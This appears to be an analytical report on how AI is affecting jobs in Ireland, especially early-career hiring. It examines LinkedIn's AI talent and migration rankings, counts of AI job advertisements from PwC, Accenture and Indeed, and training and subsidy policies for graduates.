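Humlum and Vestergaard got a different answer from the US studies mainly because they studied employers' adoption of AI rather than occupations' exposure to it. Differences between the two countries explain less, since early-career jobs also fell in exposed Danish occupations, and Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones. Studies of exposure pick up the effects of AI together with everything else that hit the same occupations. Studying adoption removes most of those other effects, but it also misses any effect of AI on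 employers that haven't adopted it.

The two adoption studies also define adoption differently. In the Danish study, it means encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which is cheap and which nearly half of workplaces did. In the other, it means advertising for someone to build AI into the business, which is expensive and rare. It is plausible that only the second kind of adoption reduces a firm's need for juniors. In that case, both results could be right, and most employers had not adopted AI deeply enough by 2024 to reduce junior hiring.

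Timing may explain part of the difference between the Danish and Stanford results. The Danish data stop before AI systems could carry out long tasks with little supervision, while the gap in the Stanford payroll data kept growing until at least June 2026. Repeating the Danish survey now would be more informative than arguing about the old one. But timing can't explain the whole difference, since the payroll gap was already large in 2024.

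Some of the disagreement comes from studies measuring different outcomes. Tucker found that the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the rate divides hires by the number of young workers employed, which had fallen. If hires and jobs both fall 12%, the rate is the same as before even though there are 12% fewer jobs. LinkedIn divides by all its members in the country, so its hiring rate doesn't have this particular flaw.

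British studies are probably the nearest guide for Ireland. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. That fits the falls in LinkedIn's British data. But the research relies on exposure to AI, so it is open to the objection raised by Lambert and Schindler, whose own data include the UK.

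### What an Irish study would need

An Irish study as strong as these would need a record of nearly everyone's job, including their age, occupation and employer. The CSO's payroll count of employees could be a starting point, since it avoids the Labour Force Survey's sampling error. If the tax records behind it don't show occupation, the CSO would have to link them to another source, such as the census. The data would also have to begin well before the pandemic, which Hrynczuk's chart does not.

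Researchers would then have to find out which employers use AI and when they started. Denmark has about six million people, only slightly more than Ireland, and its statistics office invited 115,000 workers to each round of the survey. An Irish version could improve on it by asking employers when they adopted AI, which the Danish survey didn't record, and whether they had held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do. It would also need to measure home working.

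Multinationals would complicate an Irish study. If three or four large firms adopt AI early and also cut their graduate intakes on orders from headquarters in California, comparing adopters with other firms will make those cuts look like a strong effect of AI. Researchers could leave out each large employer in turn and see whether the result holds. They could also compare juniors with seniors in the same firm, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did, though that wouldn't help if headquarters had frozen only graduate recruitment. Even with these checks, the study could probably estimate AI's effect only for exposed occupations as a group. The Danish estimates for single occupations were imprecise, and Irish estimates for junior data analysts would be no more precise.

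LinkedIn and Microsoft, which publish the Pulse, could do part of this sooner. LinkedIn has the profiles that Hosseini and Lichtinger's method requires, and Microsoft knows which Irish employers pay for its AI tools. Combining the two would raise confidentiality questions, and outside researchers would have to run the analysis because Microsoft has an obvious interest in the result. More simply, LinkedIn could publish figures for junior and senior hiring within the same Irish occupations, as it already does for four types of work in Britain.

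## What does ranking fourth for AI engineering talent mean?

The ranking that IDA's chief executive promoted to investors also comes from LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn classes 1.31% of its members in Ireland as AI engineering talent, which Kitson reports is the fourth-highest share in the world, behind Israel, Singapore and Luxembourg and ahead of Germany, the UK and France. That is about 26,000 people, or one in every 210 people in the country, based on the "over two million" Irish members that IDA cited in edition 8.

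The ranking probably describes 2025 rather than autumn 2026, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, reports the same 1.31% for Ireland, using LinkedIn data for 2025. Israel (2.10%), Singapore (1.82%) and Luxembourg (1.60%) ranked above Ireland, while Switzerland (1.25%), Finland (1.23%), and Estonia and Germany (1.15% each) were just below. Ireland was closer to Germany than to Luxembourg. It would have needed about 5,800 more AI engineers to match Luxembourg, and 1,200 fewer would have left it level with Switzerland.

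"In the world" also overstates how many countries are compared. According to *LinkedIn data*, the OECD's methodology note, the comparison includes countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force, plus India. The LinkedIn charts in Stanford HAI's report cover 40 to 50 countries and exclude China and Japan.

### How LinkedIn decides who counts

LinkedIn identifies AI talent by members' job titles and the skills they list. Members qualify if they list at least two AI skills or work in an AI job, according to *Israeli women are nearly three times more represented in AI*, from the Israeli technology news site CTech. LinkedIn treats an occupation as an AI job if AI skills are common among the people in it, as they are for machine learning engineers and data scientists. In August 2023, it classed 121 of the skills in its catalogue as AI skills, according to its *Future of Work Report*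 (2023).

Since 2023, LinkedIn has divided AI skills into two groups. AI engineering includes machine learning, computer vision and TensorFlow (a software library for building AI models). AI literacy includes prompt engineering and using ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. Only the first group should count towards AI engineering talent, so an accountant who lists just ChatGPT and prompt engineering would not be counted.

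A data scientist at an insurance company counts as AI talent because of the job title, even if the work is mostly spreadsheets. A physics graduate who lists machine learning and deep learning after an online course counts under the rule CTech gives. One passage of the OECD's note would exclude the graduate because it defines AI talent as people who work in an AI job, but another implies that skills can be enough. LinkedIn doesn't test anyone's skills, so the 26,000 must include some people who have never built an AI system.

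### Why 2.09% became 1.31%

In edition 8, IDA Ireland reported that 2.09% of Irish members were "AI talent" in 2022, up from 0.34% in 2016. The 2022 figure would be about 42,000 people. Comparing it with the 1.31% in edition 12 would suggest that Ireland had lost more than a third of its AI specialists during an AI boom.

The two figures use different definitions. Edition 8 counted members who had added AI skills to their profiles or worked in an AI occupation, and it did not separate AI engineering from AI literacy. Separating them probably explains little of the drop, because ChatGPT was only a month old at the end of 2022 and few people would have listed it as a skill. A change in how LinkedIn counts general programming skills is a more likely cause. The AI skills that Irish members added most often between 2015 and 2021 included "data structures" and Pandas, a tool for handling tables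 of data. A web developer might list both. If LinkedIn no longer counts such skills, or now requires two skills where it used to require one, thousands of programmers would have dropped out of the total even though their work was the same.

Men were about 1.9 times as likely as women to be counted as AI talent under both the old and new definitions. Under the old one, 2.55% of men and 1.36% of women among Irish members were AI talent in 2022. Under the new one, Stanford HAI's charts show 1.64% and 0.88% for 2025.

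A better comparison is with LinkedIn's data for 2024, when Ireland ranked seventh with 1.11%. The Jerusalem Post reports that this was four places higher than in 2023. It also says that LinkedIn included literacy skills in the 2024 figures, so the definition may have changed again for 2025. Still, the two years are probably close enough to compare, and Ireland's rise looks real. If LinkedIn had dropped a large group of people for 2025, the shares should have fallen in most countries. Estonia's slipped from the 1.17% in Ammon News' *10 countries with the highest concentration of AI talent globally* to 1.15%, but Israel's rose from 1.98% to 2.10% and Singapore's from 1.64% to 1.82%.

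On two million members, that rise is about 4,000 people in a year. That doesn't necessarily mean 4,000 new jobs or hires. People can join the AI total without being hired, for example when their employer changes their title from software engineer to machine learning engineer, or when they add two AI skills to their profile. This is one reason the AI share could grow by 18% while the Irish hiring rate fell.

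### Why small countries come out on top

None of the top four countries has more than about ten million people. Chua Pei Ying, LinkedIn's chief economist for Asia-Pacific, suggested that companies in the small leading countries may train their staff well, or that governments there may encourage learning. These explanations may be right, but small countries also have an arithmetical advantage in the ranking.

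If a technology company opened an AI office with 500 engineers in Dublin, Ireland's share would rise by 0.025 percentage points, because the country has only two million members. That is about 40% of its lead over Switzerland. In a country with 20 million members, the same office would add a tenth as much. Ireland has persuaded many multinationals to open offices in and around Dublin, and it has no large population elsewhere to bring the national share down.

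Big countries can have equally dense clusters that a national average hides. *How AI is Changing the Workforce* (Kimbrough, 2025), a set of slides by LinkedIn's chief economist, puts AI talent at 0.8% of members in the United States, too low for the top 15 countries. The share was 1.7% in both Washington state, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, and Massachusetts. Both states have more people than Ireland. If LinkedIn ranked American states alongside countries, Ireland would drop at least two places.

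The ranking also depends on the denominator. LinkedIn divides by its own members, although The Jerusalem Post describes the shares as percentages of the workforce. Where only a technical minority uses the site, AI engineers will make up a larger share of members than of workers. CTech reports that Israel came first in an earlier LinkedIn index by share of members, but fifth relative to the working-age population and sixth relative to the working population. LinkedIn's method may lower Ireland's rank, because membership there equals about two-thirds of the labour force and must include many people outside technology.

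An employer that needs to recruit several hundred AI engineers would also care more about how many live within reach of the office than about a high share. Large cities in large countries do better on that measure.

### Seventh, second, fourth and fourteenth

Some other rankings of Irish AI talent published in 2026 are less independent than they look. Healy, writing about the Department of Finance's February paper, reported that Ireland had the fourth-highest concentration of AI talent in the EU, based on LinkedIn data. This fits the 2024 results, in which Ireland ranked seventh in the world and three of the six countries ahead of it (Israel, Singapore and Switzerland) were outside the EU. The "fourth in the EU" ranking from early 2026 and the "fourth in the world" ranking from October are therefore most likely from two different years of the same series.

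In August the Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, which advises the Irish government, ranked Ireland second in the EU for AI skills, behind Luxembourg. In *Ireland's labour market emerges as a global front runner*, Ireland's Department of Enterprise presented this as evidence that Ireland was a leader. The ranking probably uses LinkedIn data, as the Pulse does, in which case it doesn't add any support to the Pulse. LinkedIn's 2025 data also put Ireland second in the EU behind Luxembourg, once Israel and Singapore are removed, and the group's note *How AI is Transforming the Irish Labour Market* (2025) linked to a LinkedIn report on AI in the EU.

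IrishCentral's *Ireland among the world's top AI talent hubs, data reveals* (2026) reports the lowest placing, 14th in an "AI Talent Index", and attributes it to a highly skilled AI workforce and strong demand for AI professionals. An index that combines supply with demand measures something different from LinkedIn's share, and Ireland's place in it would depend on the weight given to each. The gap between fourth and 14th therefore doesn't suggest that either result is wrong.

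For a check on LinkedIn's classification, the best source is Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026). Interface, a European think tank that studies technology policy, used a September 2025 collection of 616 million professional profiles from Revelio Labs. It had a language model sort about 1.6 million AI professionals into three tiers:

- Tier 0 is people who know about AI but work in non-technical or neighbouring jobs.
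- Tier 1 is software and data professionals who don't develop advanced AI.
- Tier 2 is researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

Interface found 4.19 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants in Ireland, compared with 6.94 in Singapore, 3.25 in Switzerland, 3.18 in Luxembourg and 3.10 in Israel. Ireland's rate is equivalent to about 23,000 people, close to the 26,000 implied by LinkedIn's share. Because Interface divided by population, high or low LinkedIn membership can't explain Ireland's position.

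The two sources agree less closely once Interface's tiers are separated. Ireland had the highest rates in Europe for Tiers 0 and 1, but the Netherlands led the EU in Tier 2, the tier closest to what most people mean by "AI engineer". LinkedIn puts the Netherlands well behind Ireland, at 1.05%, probably because it counts every data scientist, while Interface puts those who don't use deep learning in Tier 1. Interface still names Ireland among the places with a high concentration of Tier 2 talent, so loose definitions don't fully explain Ireland's result. But the tier rankings do suggest that Ireland is stronger in software and data work generally than in building AI models.

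Interface's tiers are uncertain. The language model's output matched human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles, but the test was small, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Revelio's data, like LinkedIn's, also depend on what people choose to write about themselves.

| Ranking | What it measures | Ireland's place |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, 2024 data | AI talent as a share of members (1.11%) | 7th in the world, 4th in the EU |
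| LinkedIn, 2025 data, also in the Pulse | AI talent as a share of members (1.31%) | 4th in the world, 2nd in the EU |
| Expert Group on Future Skills Needs, 2026 | AI skills, probably from LinkedIn | 2nd in the EU |
| AI Talent Index, 2026 | Skilled workforce and demand | 14th in the world |
| Interface, September 2025 data | AI professionals in all tiers per inhabitant (4.19 per 1,000) | 1st in Europe |

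### Net AI talent migration

The Pulse also ranks Ireland fourth in the world for net AI talent migration. LinkedIn records a move when a member changes the location on their profile. The net figure is the number of AI engineers who arrived in a year minus the number who left, per 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country.

Ireland ranked second in LinkedIn data from late 2025. Irish Tech News reports the net gain in that data as 2.2 AI engineers per 10,000 members, or about 440 people. In the charts in Stanford HAI's report, Ireland's 2025 rate is slightly higher, at 2.48 (about 500 people), but it ranks fourth, behind Luxembourg (7.76), the United Arab Emirates (6.52) and Cyprus (2.93). The lower rank may simply reflect a longer list of countries, because Ireland would also be second there without the Emirates and Cyprus.

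Ireland's fourth place is very uncertain. Switzerland's rate was 2.45, and the difference of 0.03 amounts to six people among two million members. Another chart in the same report, also labelled as net AI talent migration for 2025, shows the top 15 countries and doesn't include Ireland. It gives Luxembourg 5.23 instead of 7.76. Either the charts cover different periods or groups of people, or one contains a mistake. It seems safe to say that Ireland gains more AI engineers than it loses, but not exactly where it ranks.

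A net gain of 500 from migration would also be only about an eighth of the increase of about 4,000 in Ireland's AI talent between 2024 and 2025. The rest must be people who were already in Ireland, such as new graduates, career changers and engineers with new job titles. Migration probably contributed more than an eighth, because LinkedIn may not count people who come to Ireland for a master's degree as AI engineers until after they move.

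Interface's figures on education fit that explanation. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of Ireland's AI professionals who took their first degree in India rose from 21.9% to 29.8%. In a workforce of 23,000, that increase is about 1,800 people, well above LinkedIn's estimate of net migration over a year and a half. Some of the difference may come from differences between the two companies' methods, and some from departures, which lower the net figure but not the number of people who trained in India. Ireland's high ranking depends a good deal on people educated at universities in other countries.

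The net figure doesn't show how many people arrive and leave. Irish Tech News reports that AI engineers are eight times as likely to move across borders as the average LinkedIn member. A gain of 500 could mean 1,000 arrivals and 500 departures, or 3,000 arrivals and 2,500 departures. In the second case, Ireland would be much more exposed to changes in tax or housing costs, or to better offers elsewhere. Interface found that, for the first time in the period it studied, more AI workers had recently moved from the US to Europe than from Europe to the US, and it points to American visa restrictions as a possible cause. If so, part of Ireland's gain could disappear if US policy changed.

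### What the ranking leaves out

LinkedIn counts a researcher with a famous result the same as one who has published nothing, so the share is a poor measure of research strength. Edition 8 found that Irish AI talent was most concentrated in education, at 6.36% of members in that sector, and most common among professors, postdoctoral researchers and research assistants. IDA took this as a sign of Ireland's strength in research, but it shows only that universities employed many people with AI skills, under the old definition. Switzerland and Singapore lead the world on Stanford HAI's own measure, AI researchers and developers per inhabitant.

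The ranking also counts engineers regardless of who owns their employer. An engineer who adapts an American company's product for European customers adds as much to Ireland's share as the founder of an Irish AI company, but the engineer's job depends on decisions at a foreign headquarters, and the profits go abroad. A high concentration of engineers doesn't guarantee successful local firms either. Interface describes the Netherlands as having a strong technical base but less venture capital than the European average, with most of it going to early-stage companies.

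For people starting work, the most important omission is seniority. Neither the 1.31% nor the migration rate separates trainees from engineers with twenty years' experience. If an employer cancelled its graduate programme and hired experienced AI engineers from abroad, Ireland could rise in both rankings while its own graduates had fewer entry-level jobs.

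## Is AI creating jobs in Ireland, and can new entrants get them?

AI is creating jobs in Ireland, but probably thousands rather than tens of thousands so far, and employers mostly want experienced people for them. The number of job advertisements that ask for AI skills is growing much faster, though most are for jobs that involve using AI rather than building it.

### How many people use AI?

The Pulse's finding that 63% of Irish workers use AI tools at work comes from Microsoft's Work Trend Index. According to ThinkBusiness' *47% of Irish workers reassessing career paths as AI reshapes work* (2026), the research firm 3GEM surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 workers, and the share was up from 56% in 2025. With samples that size, a seven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Use varies a lot by rank. In the previous year's survey, 91% of board-level executives used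 AI, compared with 39% of non-managers (Microsoft, 2025).

The 63% may be too high. In the same survey, 48% of workers said they had changed employer in the past year, up from 19% in 2023. That would be well over a million people changing jobs while LinkedIn's Irish hiring rate was falling. If 3GEM's sample has too many people who change jobs often, it may also have too many who like trying new software. In another survey, covered by RTÉ, 43% of Irish workers had used AI for their role in the past month, and only a small minority used it regularly.

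Ireland's third place worldwide comes from Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Use for any purpose counts, including writing a student essay. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), the company starts with anonymised usage data from its own products, not a survey. It then scales this data up using estimates of how many people in each country have a desktop computer and how much they use phones instead.

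In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Ireland ranked fourth with 48.4%, behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1%), Singapore (63.4%) and Norway (48.6%). Microsoft's *Ireland remains a top global market for AI adoption* (2026) predicted that Ireland might overtake Norway in the next quarter, and it presumably did, since the Pulse ranks Ireland third. The move from fourth to third means little, because the 0.2-point gap was probably much smaller than the error in the adjustment for phones.

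The two Microsoft figures are hard to reconcile. About 74% of people aged 15 to 64 have a job, so if 63% of them use AI at work, those workers alone make up about 47% of the age group. This leaves less than two points of the 48.4% for students and jobseekers who use a chatbot, and for workers who use one only at home. Either the survey overstates use at work or the usage data miss many people. Some respondents may have counted AI tools that aren't generative, or tools they had tried once months before.

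A third figure, which is easy to confuse with these, is the Department of Finance's 2024 estimate that 63% of employment in Ireland was *exposed* to AI. The Expert Group on Future Skills Needs repeated the estimate in its 2025 note, which Ireland's Department of Enterprise published. The 63% consists of 33% in occupations that AI is likely to complement and 30% in occupations where it might replace people. Microsoft's 63% measures use of AI rather than exposure to it, so the match is a coincidence.

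AI adoption is lower among employers than among workers. The Expert Group's note reports that just over 15% of enterprises used AI in 2024, about double the share in 2023. It also cites an OECD survey in which 33% of small and medium-sized Irish firms used generative AI, and most saw little effect on their staffing needs. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026), produced with Microsoft Ireland, surveyed 250 organisations and found that about 43% of private ones and 36% of public ones were actively using AI. The Expert Group's August 2026 report warned about uneven adoption, and The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026) describes the risk as a "two-speed economy" of large and small companies.

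### More AI advertisements, but how many more jobs?

Kitson reports that the share of LinkedIn's Irish job postings requiring AI engineering skills rose 29% between 2019 and 2025. This increase is relative, so if two postings in every 100 had required such skills in 2019, about 2.6 would have in 2025. The share grew by an average of a little more than 4% a year, which seems slow for the period in which generative AI arrived.

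The number of AI postings probably rose along with their share. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put total Irish postings in January 2026 at 7% above their pre-pandemic level, though well below the peaks of early 2022. If LinkedIn's total followed the same path, the 29% rise in the AI share means the number of AI engineering postings rose by about 38%. If total postings had instead fallen by 22%, the number of AI postings would have stayed about the same.

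Kitson reports that, in Accenture's data, AI job postings rose 10.6% in the first half of 2026, from about 18,000 to more than 20,000, while postings across six technology fields, including AI, fell 7.2%. The year's total was almost 200,000, so a 7.2% fall is about 7,500 postings, and the other five fields together lost roughly 9,500. The growth in AI postings offset only about a fifth of that loss. Accenture compared the half-year with the previous six months, not with the same months of 2025, so seasonal hiring may explain some of the changes. But the season should affect AI and cloud computing similarly, so the contrast between them is probably real.

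PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), an analysis of Irish job advertisements, shows the fastest growth. It found that advertisements requiring AI skills rose from about 16,000 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2025, when they made up 3.7% of the total. PwC divides these jobs into AI developers, who need advanced skills, and AI users, who need only AI literacy or applied skills. Its growth figures imply that advertisements for developers rose from about 1,500 to 2,600, and those for users from about 14,600 to 26,800.

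More than nine in ten of the AI advertisements were therefore for people who use AI. If an insurer readvertises a claims handler's job and adds "experience with Copilot", PwC's count rises by one although no job has been created. Graduates can usefully learn from such advertisements that employers want people who can use AI, but the advertisements aren't evidence of additional jobs.

PwC's Irish press release, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), reports that jobs requiring AI skills in Ireland have grown 83% "since 2019", against 16% for the total jobs market. Both figures match the growth between 2024 and 2025 in PwC's own charts, so the release probably gives the wrong starting year, which makes the growth look slower than it was.

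| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, in the Pulse | Share of postings requiring AI engineering skills | 2019 to 2025 | Up 29% |
| PwC | Number of advertisements requiring any AI skills | 2024 to 2025 | Up about 80% |
| PwC | Number of advertisements for AI developers | 2024 to 2025 | Up 73%, to about 2,600 |
| Accenture | Number of AI-related postings | Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Up 10.6% |

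Broader definitions give larger numbers. TechBuzz Ireland's *1 in 10 job postings now reference AI* (2026) reports Indeed's count of all postings that mention AI. According to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, the Expert Group reported in August 2026 that Ireland was generating AI jobs at two to three times the pace of other EU countries. The group's 2025 note used Indeed's data. If the new report does too, it compares the shares of postings that mention AI, and "generating AI jobs" is too strong a description.

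The number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of jobs. PwC's charts add up to about 776,000 Irish advertisements in 2025, more than one for every four people in work. Accenture's total of almost 200,000 technology advertisements in a year exceeds the 169,500 people employed in the whole ICT sector in early 2026. Employers and agencies must be advertising many vacancies more than once. PwC's total has also grown far more since 2018 than Indeed's, probably because PwC's data supplier now collects from more websites. Changes in coverage affect shares of advertisements less than totals, so shares are usually more reliable.

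The Pulse also lists the five fastest-growing AI occupations in Ireland in 2026: AI engineer, machine learning engineer, data annotator, analytics specialist and data analyst. Data annotators label the examples that AI systems learn from. This may be the easiest of the five jobs to enter, but the work is often temporary. The inclusion of data analysts is surprising, because the Pulse also found signs that junior recruitment in data analysis had fallen more sharply. Both can be true if employers are hiring experienced analysts, or if data analyst jobs are growing quickly only compared with other AI occupations.

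### Investment and jobs at multinationals

IDA's case that AI brings employment rests mainly on investment. Kitson reports that IDA client companies committed €2.5 billion to research, development and innovation in 2025, and that about two-thirds of the supported projects involved AI. Dublin attracted 25 AI-related foreign investment projects from the start of 2025, the fourth-highest number among European cities. None of these figures measures jobs, and an AI research project could be an attempt to automate work in the company's Irish office.

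Some companies have said how many jobs their projects will create. Anthropic announced plans in March 2026 for 200 Irish jobs in engineering, operations, sales and compliance, according to The Irish Times. Most of the 25 projects are probably smaller, but even if all were that large, they would create 5,000 jobs, about a quarter of the number the ICT sector lost in the year to early 2026.

The Pulse also cites LinkedIn's figure of 1.3 million jobs that AI and its infrastructure created worldwide between 2023 and 2025. Irish Tech News describes these as "new collar" job opportunities that include data annotators. Ireland has about one in 650 of LinkedIn's members, so its proportionate share would be about 2,000 jobs. The Expert Group's note put Ireland's concentration of AI talent at 1.69 times the global average, which would raise that share to about 3,400 jobs, still only about 0.1% of Irish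 employment.

Employment at IDA's clients grew by 1.5% in 2025. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Annual Employment Survey 2025*, the official survey of companies that work with state development agencies, reports 306,679 permanent full-time jobs at foreign-owned companies, 3,848 more than a year earlier. Industry accounted for 2,800 of the extra jobs, including 1,267 in chemicals and 804 in medical devices. Foreign-owned services companies, which include most of the technology multinationals, added only 1,048. Financial services added more than that, so employment in the other services fell overall. Most of the growth was therefore probably not due to AI.

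The Irish and foreign-owned companies in the survey also added about a third fewer jobs before subtracting losses, 25,840 in 2025 compared with 38,303 in 2024. Gross losses fell by about the same proportion, so total employment still grew. The low losses that IDA emphasises are good for people who already have jobs, but someone looking for a first job depends more on gross gains.

### Who gets the AI jobs?

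Recruiters and officials mostly describe demand for experienced people. Morgan McKinley's *Ireland Employment Monitor* reports that AI adoption was "intensifying the hunt for experienced AI specialists" in late 2025, and the Expert Group's note mentions anecdotal evidence that many AI positions require previous work experience. Audrey O'Mahony of Accenture said that much of the demand was for "early-career professionals", but most of the Accenture postings that specify a level require three to five years' experience, so new graduates would not qualify.

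The Irish Times' *What effect is AI having on entry-level roles in Ireland?* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from recruiters, who see graduate hiring tightening but also a wider range of entry-level roles. PwC goes further, saying that AI is turning some junior jobs into more senior ones and that these jobs are growing.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that 52% of the new skills in the US entry-level jobs most exposed to AI were "traditionally senior", such as mentorship, people management and stakeholder management, compared with 7% in the least exposed jobs. The analysis covers 2.4 million entry-level jobs. PwC treats an advertisement as entry-level if it asks for no more than two years' experience. It calls a skill traditionally senior if, in 2019, advertisements for experienced workers mentioned it more than 50 times and entry-level ones mentioned it at most five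 times.

PwC divides the most exposed entry-level jobs into those it calls "seniorised", which had come to require enough of these skills by 2025, and the rest. Advertisements for seniorised jobs rose 35% between 2019 and 2025, while those for the others fell 10%. PwC concludes that junior workers are better off in jobs that AI has made more demanding.

The method may have produced much of that gap by itself. A skill counts as new in an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it at most five times in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. Because the test uses counts rather than percentages, an occupation with more advertisements in 2025 passes it more easily. For example, two hypothetical occupations might each have 1,000 entry-level advertisements in 2019, with three in each mentioning mentorship. If the first had 1,350 advertisements in 2025 and the second had 900, and 1% mentioned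 mentorship in both, the first would have 13 or 14 mentions and the second would have nine. Mentorship would then count as new only in the first occupation.

In this example, the occupation that grew 35% counts as more senior and the one that shrank 10% doesn't, although employers changed their requirements by the same amount in both. PwC acknowledges a similar problem in its Irish analysis, where larger numbers of advertisements explain some of the increase in new skills. It could test how much this matters by using percentages instead of counts. Until it does, the 35% is weak evidence that demanding junior jobs are doing well.

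PwC published no comparable entry-level figures for Ireland. Its Irish data do show skill requirements changing faster in jobs more exposed to AI, with an average score of 4.45 in the most exposed quarter of occupations and 1.15 in the least exposed. The score, explained in PwC's *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026), is the sum of the changes in the share of advertisements mentioning each skill, counting both increases and decreases as positive. If one skill goes from 50% of advertisements to 65% and another from 30% to 25%, the score is 0.15 plus 0.05, or 0.20. An occupation where employers dropped several senior requirements would also score highly, so the Irish figures don't show that junior jobs are becoming more senior.

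Even if PwC is right about the requirements, most new entrants would struggle to meet them, because it is hard to learn people management without a job. PwC also found that, in a group of four countries dominated by the US, entry-level advertisements had stopped growing for the jobs most exposed to AI but kept rising for less exposed jobs. It warns that AI may not be the cause. In its survey of chief executives, 49% expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, and only 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring.

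### Would more training create junior posts?

Nearly all the proposals in Ireland concern skills. When the Pulse came out, James O'Connor of Microsoft Ireland called for an "all-of-society approach to skills", and IDA's chief executive promised continued investment in talent, infrastructure and adoption. *Ireland risks failing to capitalise on multi-billion euro AI opportunity* (2026), from the business group Ibec, estimated that 64% of roles will need significant reskilling and called for a national shift to lifelong learning. In September an expert group, apparently the one on future skills, asked for more education and training and closer work with business. The Irish Times' *Almost 50,000 more digital specialists needed by 2030, agency says* (2026) reported the group's forecast.

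The government broadly agrees. In February, the Department of Finance's response to its own findings on young workers was skills, lifelong learning and support for businesses. In August, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, welcomed the Expert Group's report and said the government was "continuing to invest heavily", but the Department of Enterprise gave no figure and announced no new scheme. None of the supports listed in the Expert Group's 2025 note pays an employer to take on a trainee. They were a national AI strategy, an advisory council, digital skills programmes and help for companies from the state agencies.

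Training can help graduates find work if employers have posts they can't fill, and some evidence suggests they do. ThinkBusiness reports that employers faced skills shortages in the third quarter of 2026, though the number of professional jobseekers had risen by half. A graduate who uses AI well might also produce enough to justify a salary that a firm would otherwise not pay. Many workers want help too, since only 40% of those in Microsoft's survey said they had received enough AI training or guidance.

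But much of the shortage in Accenture's figures is of people with three to five years' experience, which no course can provide. If 1,000 graduates compete for 840 junior posts, training them all in AI changes who gets hired, but 160 still go without a post unless employers respond by creating more. The shortage of middle managers that the recruiter Trayc Keevans predicted could also arrive around 2030, when Ireland is supposed to need almost 50,000 more digital specialists.

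The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives different advice for a shortage of skills and a shortage of demand for them. The Pulse cites Ireland's first place in the IMF's Skill Readiness Index as a strength, but the index measures how well countries equip workers with emerging skills, not whether employers want to hire them. The IMF's *Picture This* (2026) recommends more education and reskilling for countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, where demand for new skills is strong and trained workers are scarce. For countries with a strong supply of skills, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recommends helping firms use those skills, through innovation and access to credit. Ireland ranks first for readiness and its number of professional jobseekers is rising quickly, so it seems to need at least some of this second kind of help.

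The Expert Group's concern about uneven adoption is closer to that advice. If small Irish firms used more AI, they might grow and hire graduates who can no longer get into the multinationals. But they might also employ fewer juniors, as American adopters did in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. Jaumotte and colleagues found that the spread of AI skills was associated with lower employment in occupations that are highly exposed to AI but little complemented by it, which they consider a particular challenge for young people. Wider adoption could therefore worsen the shortage of junior posts, at least in those occupations.

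The state could support entry-level posts directly by subsidising wages in a first professional job, or by expanding apprenticeships in software and accountancy, where the trainee is an employee from the start. IDA could ask for graduate places when it supports a research project. Some employers would collect a subsidy for graduates they were going to hire anyway, and a condition on graduate places might persuade an investor to choose another country. But without such policies, firms will probably train too few graduates, because a graduate they train may leave for a competitor after three years, just when that graduate becomes the kind of person Accenture says everyone wants.
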